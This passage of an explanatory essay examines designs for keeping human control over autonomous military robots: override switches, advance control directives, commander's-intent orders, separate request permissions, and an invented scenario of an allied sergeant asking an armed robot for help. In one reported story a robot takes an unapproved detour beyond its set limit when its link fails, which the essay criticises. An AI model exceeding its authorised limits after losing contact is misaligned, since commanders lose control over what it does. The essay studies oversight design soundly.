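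Engineers who followed this literally would create a dangerous fault. Suppose the operator stops an attack, so G and O are both 1. A bus then pulls up beside the target, and the governor withdraws its own permission. G is now 0 and O is still 1, so the formula permits fire at the moment when the operator and the software both oppose it. The two-person check ought to catch this. It would be safer, though, to give the operator's stop its own switch, S, and the two-person permission another, K:

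(G OR K) AND NOT S.

While S is on, the robot can't fire, whatever the values of G and K.

People outside the chain of command can use neither override. The design allows only military personnel to be in charge of the robot, and the stop works from the operator's console, so a doctor in a hospital under attack would have to reach the operator. Designers could fairly easily let outsiders press S. They should not give an outsider one of the two keys for K, because that would remove either the operator or the superior from the decision.

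Operators also need to know when to stop a weapon. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) points out that a person with a veto may have very little time to use it, and calls for guidelines on when to do so. In its example, a weapon is fighting an enemy weapon that will stop only when it has destroyed its opponent. The first weapon then starts attacking targets beyond those its operator first selected. Stopping it might prevent an unlawful attack, or it might leave friendly troops defenceless.

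### Orders given in advance

Overrides are useless if the robot can't reach anyone. Devitt's chapter *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document in which a commander authorises, before the mission, a limited set of actions that a machine may take when nobody can intervene. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

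The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, and the limits on each. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, and who is responsible for what. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people can follow them. When communications return, the machine would send the commander a record of what it did.

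Orders given in advance let the commander make hard decisions with time and advice, instead of in a few seconds during a battle. They are also a natural place to define the emergency exception. For example, a directive could specify that allied soldiers with valid certificates may ask for up to ten minutes of observation.

Devitt doesn't go that far, but asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens if doing so would reveal the vessel's position, and leaves the question open. A commander could reasonably answer yes for a vessel surveying the seabed and no for one hiding near an enemy port. The hidden vessel might instead move away and then report the boat's position. Devitt also holds commanders responsible for what their machines fail to do, so a commander whose directive left out strangers in distress would have to defend that omission as a decision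 to ignore them.

Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine won't change its mind about the agreement. This deals with changing wishes but not with changing circumstances, which are at least as much of a problem in war.

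When a patient's advance directive doesn't quite fit the situation, doctors and relatives can interpret it, but a robot that has lost its communications link has only its software. A patient also accepts risks to their own body, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk, including civilians who never agreed to it. The case for directives is therefore strongest for narrow tasks that would harm few people if they went wrong, such as searching tunnels for trapped miners, one of Devitt's examples.

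Software can check some of these orders before the machine leaves. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) write a mission as a flowchart of goals. Each goal can end because the machine has succeeded, has failed or is about to break a constraint. If it is about to break a constraint, the flowchart can direct it to a different goal. A constraint can require the machine to consult a human commander before using lethal force. A logic program checks whether any route through the flowchart would break the rules.

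The proof assumes that the machine can recognise when it is about to break a constraint. Recognising this was the main difficulty in the 2015 strike. The crew didn't realise they were looking at a hospital, so a better rule about hospitals wouldn't have helped.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues take the term "meaningful human command" from Devitt but use it differently. Their commander gives the machine an aim and some limits, and lets it work out how to achieve the aim. They prefer this to close human control because an enemy can jam the link that control depends on, people can't keep up with machines that make decisions very quickly, and an army gains little from an autonomous robot if someone has to supervise every move. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command, so a commander can answer for a robot without steering it.

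They illustrate this with a fictional ground robot. A munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious. Enemy air defences keep helicopters away, so the commander decides to use the robot. A medic loads the soldier onto it, and it proposes three routes. One is fast but exposed, one follows a partly hidden track, and one is well hidden but slow and steep.

The commander chooses the track and tells the robot to prioritize concealment over speed. If its risk of detection rises above normal limits, the robot must report immediately. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander with a recommendation. The robot repeats the mission back to the commander before it sets out.

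On the way, it raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2% to 3% to the journey, which is within its limit, and it reports the delay in a short message. Then it reaches the fallen tree and the 7% detour, fails to get its message through, and goes ahead. The commander approves when the second message arrives. The story doesn't give a travel time, but on a 40-minute journey the limit would be two minutes and the detour would exceed it by 48 seconds.

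Two competent officers could read even this simple order differently. "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean that the robot must wait for an answer, or only that it must report what it is doing. The chapter treats the detour as unapproved, which suggests that the robot should have waited if it could. It is also unclear whether the delay from the dust counts towards the limit. If it does, and the 7% doesn't already include it, the total is 9% or 10%.

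The ambiguity does no harm in the story, because the robot would drive the soldier to hospital under any reasonable interpretation. It would matter much more if the robot had a machine gun and a vague order to protect nearby troops. Current AI models would probably understand the commander's words as well as a junior officer would, but they couldn't recover a decision that the commander never made. When the robot repeats its orders, the commander could usefully ask, "What will you do if I don't answer?"

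Hepworth and colleagues are more confident than an earlier researcher, who judged machines only partly suited to following a commander's intent or taking initiative. They change both ratings to "yes", with limits on initiative. They base this on recent progress in AI and on their own story, which is weak evidence because they decided how it would end.

People can also misinterpret the machine's behavior. In the chapter's hypothetical example, a supply vehicle keeps following a platoon's sergeant because of a quirk in its training, and the soldiers mistake this for affection. An allied patrol might similarly think a robot stopping nearby had come to help.

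The story's most troubling feature is that the robot gains freedom when it loses its communications link. This is sensible when someone is bleeding on the stretcher, but if the same rule applied to weapons, an enemy with a jammer could increase what the robot was allowed to attack.

### Separate permissions to ask, act, interrupt and keep no record

A rule for outside requests could avoid that problem by treating each permission separately. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of robots that work together while each keeps its own rules. The paper covers requests between robots, not from soldiers. In one example, a delivery robot that needs to get through a secured door asks another robot to open it.

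Four permissions govern the request:

- **Request:** whether the delivery robot may ask. It may.
- **Execution:** whether the other robot may open the door. It may.
- **Override:** whether the request may displace the other robot's own plans. It may not.
- **Audit:** whether the robots must keep a record. They must.

"Override" has a narrower meaning here than in Arkin's design. An override can be unavailable, give the request some priority, let the request interrupt other work, or apply only in emergencies.

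Permission to make a request never authorizes the requested action. The second robot checks its own rules and condition, and can accept the request, postpone it, negotiate or refuse. The first robot can't tell the second how to do the job. In the opening example, an ally could therefore let every patrol call its drones without promising that any would come.

The authority to make requests doesn't pass automatically from one party to the next. If robot A may ask robot B for help, and B may ask robot C, A still can't ask C unless someone has separately allowed it. Suppose an army lets an allied battalion ask one of the army's drones to look behind a ridge. The battalion can't give a local militia the same right, but it could make the militia's request itself and take responsibility for it.

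The request should still name the militia as its source. In the 2015 strike, nobody told the gunship's crew that the coordinates had come from Afghan forces.

Some of the paper's rules would need to change for weapons. For example, when someone withdraws a robot's permission, the withdrawal takes effect at the next request and doesn't interrupt an action already under way. That would be unacceptable for a robot that is firing, though it may be right for one carrying a casualty, who could die if abandoned halfway.

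Another rule is that a failure gives a system no new authority. Hepworth's robot appears to break this rule by taking an unapproved detour when its message fails. The commander could resolve the conflict by writing the extra freedom into the order, for instance "up to 5% without asking, and up to 15% if you can't reach me". Losing the link would then activate a permission the commander had already considered, and jamming could never give the robot any other permission.

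Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may work badly in military operations and emergencies, where a commander may need to direct every robot at once and checking several permissions takes time. These problems are a good reason to settle most of the permissions before the robot leaves.

### An illustration: one soldier, three requests

The following example is invented. It combines these designs, and no army is known to use a system like it.

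A ground robot with a camera, a stretcher and a machine gun is driving back empty from a supply run. That morning its commander signed a directive covering requests from allied soldiers, and the two armies had already exchanged public keys. At 2 p.m. an allied sergeant in a ditch beside the road calls the robot on a tablet with a valid certificate. He may make any request listed in the directive, but the robot's answer depends on which one he makes.

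| | Observe | Evacuate a casualty | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the robot act? | Yes | Yes, if it is empty and someone's life is in danger | Only if its operator and the operator's superior both approve |
| May the request interrupt its own task? | For up to ten minutes | In an emergency | Only with the same two approvals |
| When does the commanding unit hear? | As the robot starts | Before it leaves, with two minutes to object | Before any shot |
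| What if the unit is out of reach? | The robot observes and reports later | The robot goes and keeps trying to report | The robot refuses and tells the sergeant at once |
| Does the robot keep a record? | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a refusal |

The sergeant first asks the robot to look behind a farmhouse. It checks his certificate, starts observing, and notifies its commanding unit. It doesn't wait for a reply, because a mistaken look does little harm and the threshold for acting is low. The camera shows two men with rifles, but the robot can't tell whose side they are on.

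At 2.06 the sergeant asks the robot to take a badly wounded private to a field hospital 40 minutes away. The robot sends the request to its commanding unit, with the route and a short video of the casualty, and soldiers begin loading him. If the unit confirms that it has received the message but doesn't object within two minutes, the robot may go. The unit might object because one of its own soldiers is waiting for the same stretcher.

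If no confirmation arrives, the robot treats the unit as out of reach. It leaves as soon as the private is on board, follows the limits in its directive, and sends its report when the link returns. The unit can then order it to turn back, but an operator should have to check the private's condition first.

Suppose the men behind the farmhouse start shooting before the robot has left, and the sergeant asks it to fire at the building. None of the robot's obligations covers a target chosen by an outsider, so the governor blocks the shot. With a working link, the robot passes on the sergeant's request, the video and the reason the shot was blocked. The attack can go ahead only if the operator and the superior both approve. Either can refuse, perhaps because the earlier video shows a family going into the farmhouse. The sergeant holds neither key, but he can stop the attack by himself if he sees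 his own soldiers running towards the building.

If the link is down, the robot won't fire at the farmhouse on the sergeant's word. It tells him immediately so that he can look for other help, and it can still take the private away. The sergeant might die because of this refusal, even though he was right about the target. The commander accepted that risk when signing the directive.

A commander who found the risk too high could approve return fire in advance, against people the robot detects shooting at friendly troops within a marked area. This would protect more patrols, but the robot would have to identify the shooters correctly without anyone checking. Even if it did, firing at two gunmen in the window of a house could hit children in the back room.

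The sergeant's permissions don't apply to other people near him. If a local policeman asks to use the sergeant's tablet to send the robot to another house, the sergeant has to decide whether to make that request himself. If he does, the record would show his name, and his army could ask him why he made the request.

These decisions would be less clear-cut than the table suggests. "Someone's life is in danger" is a medical judgment, and the robot would have to make it from a short video, a frightened sergeant's description, and perhaps a pulse sensor on the stretcher. When the robot is unsure, the directive should let it assume that a possible casualty's life is in danger, since an unnecessary trip usually does much less harm than a death.

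### What researchers have tested

The responsibility advisor was only partly built when Arkin and colleagues described it, and the working part covered the steps before a mission. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and tried to start two missions based on real events. One involved Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the other a helicopter crew told to kill a wounded man. The software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. The test didn't cover either override, and it showed only that the software could find the relevant rules, not that soldiers would make better decisions after reading them. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would ever use the system.

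Brutzman and colleagues have more practical experience. Their mission software grew out of decades of work that included sea trials with two autonomous underwater vehicles. But they report no trial in which a machine stopped to consult a commander before using lethal force.

Neither advance control directives nor the version of human command that Hepworth and colleagues propose has been put into practice. Remote operators direct the Ukrainian robots that carry wounded soldiers, so those missions don't test whether a machine can interpret a commander's intent.

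Qin and colleagues tested their permissions only in simulation, with four robots in the main experiment and up to 16 in a later one. They ran five kinds of task 20 times each and compared their design with two alternatives, one in which a central controller ran everything and one in which each robot consisted of several software agents. Records from their design showed who had asked, who had acted and who had supervised in 98% of events, compared with 84% under central control and 53% with several agents per robot. Robots using their design completed 93% of their tasks, about the same as the 94% under central control. The researchers acknowledge that they built both alternatives themselves, which may have favoured their own design.

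Removing the checks on which robots could trust each other raised the success rate from 95% to 97%, because the checks had blocked some legitimate requests. But the robots then had more conflicts over who was in charge. An army would face a similar choice when deciding how strictly to check allied soldiers.

The simulation delayed messages by up to half a second but never lost one. It therefore didn't test what the robots would do when a message failed to arrive, which is when a patrol would most need an emergency exception.
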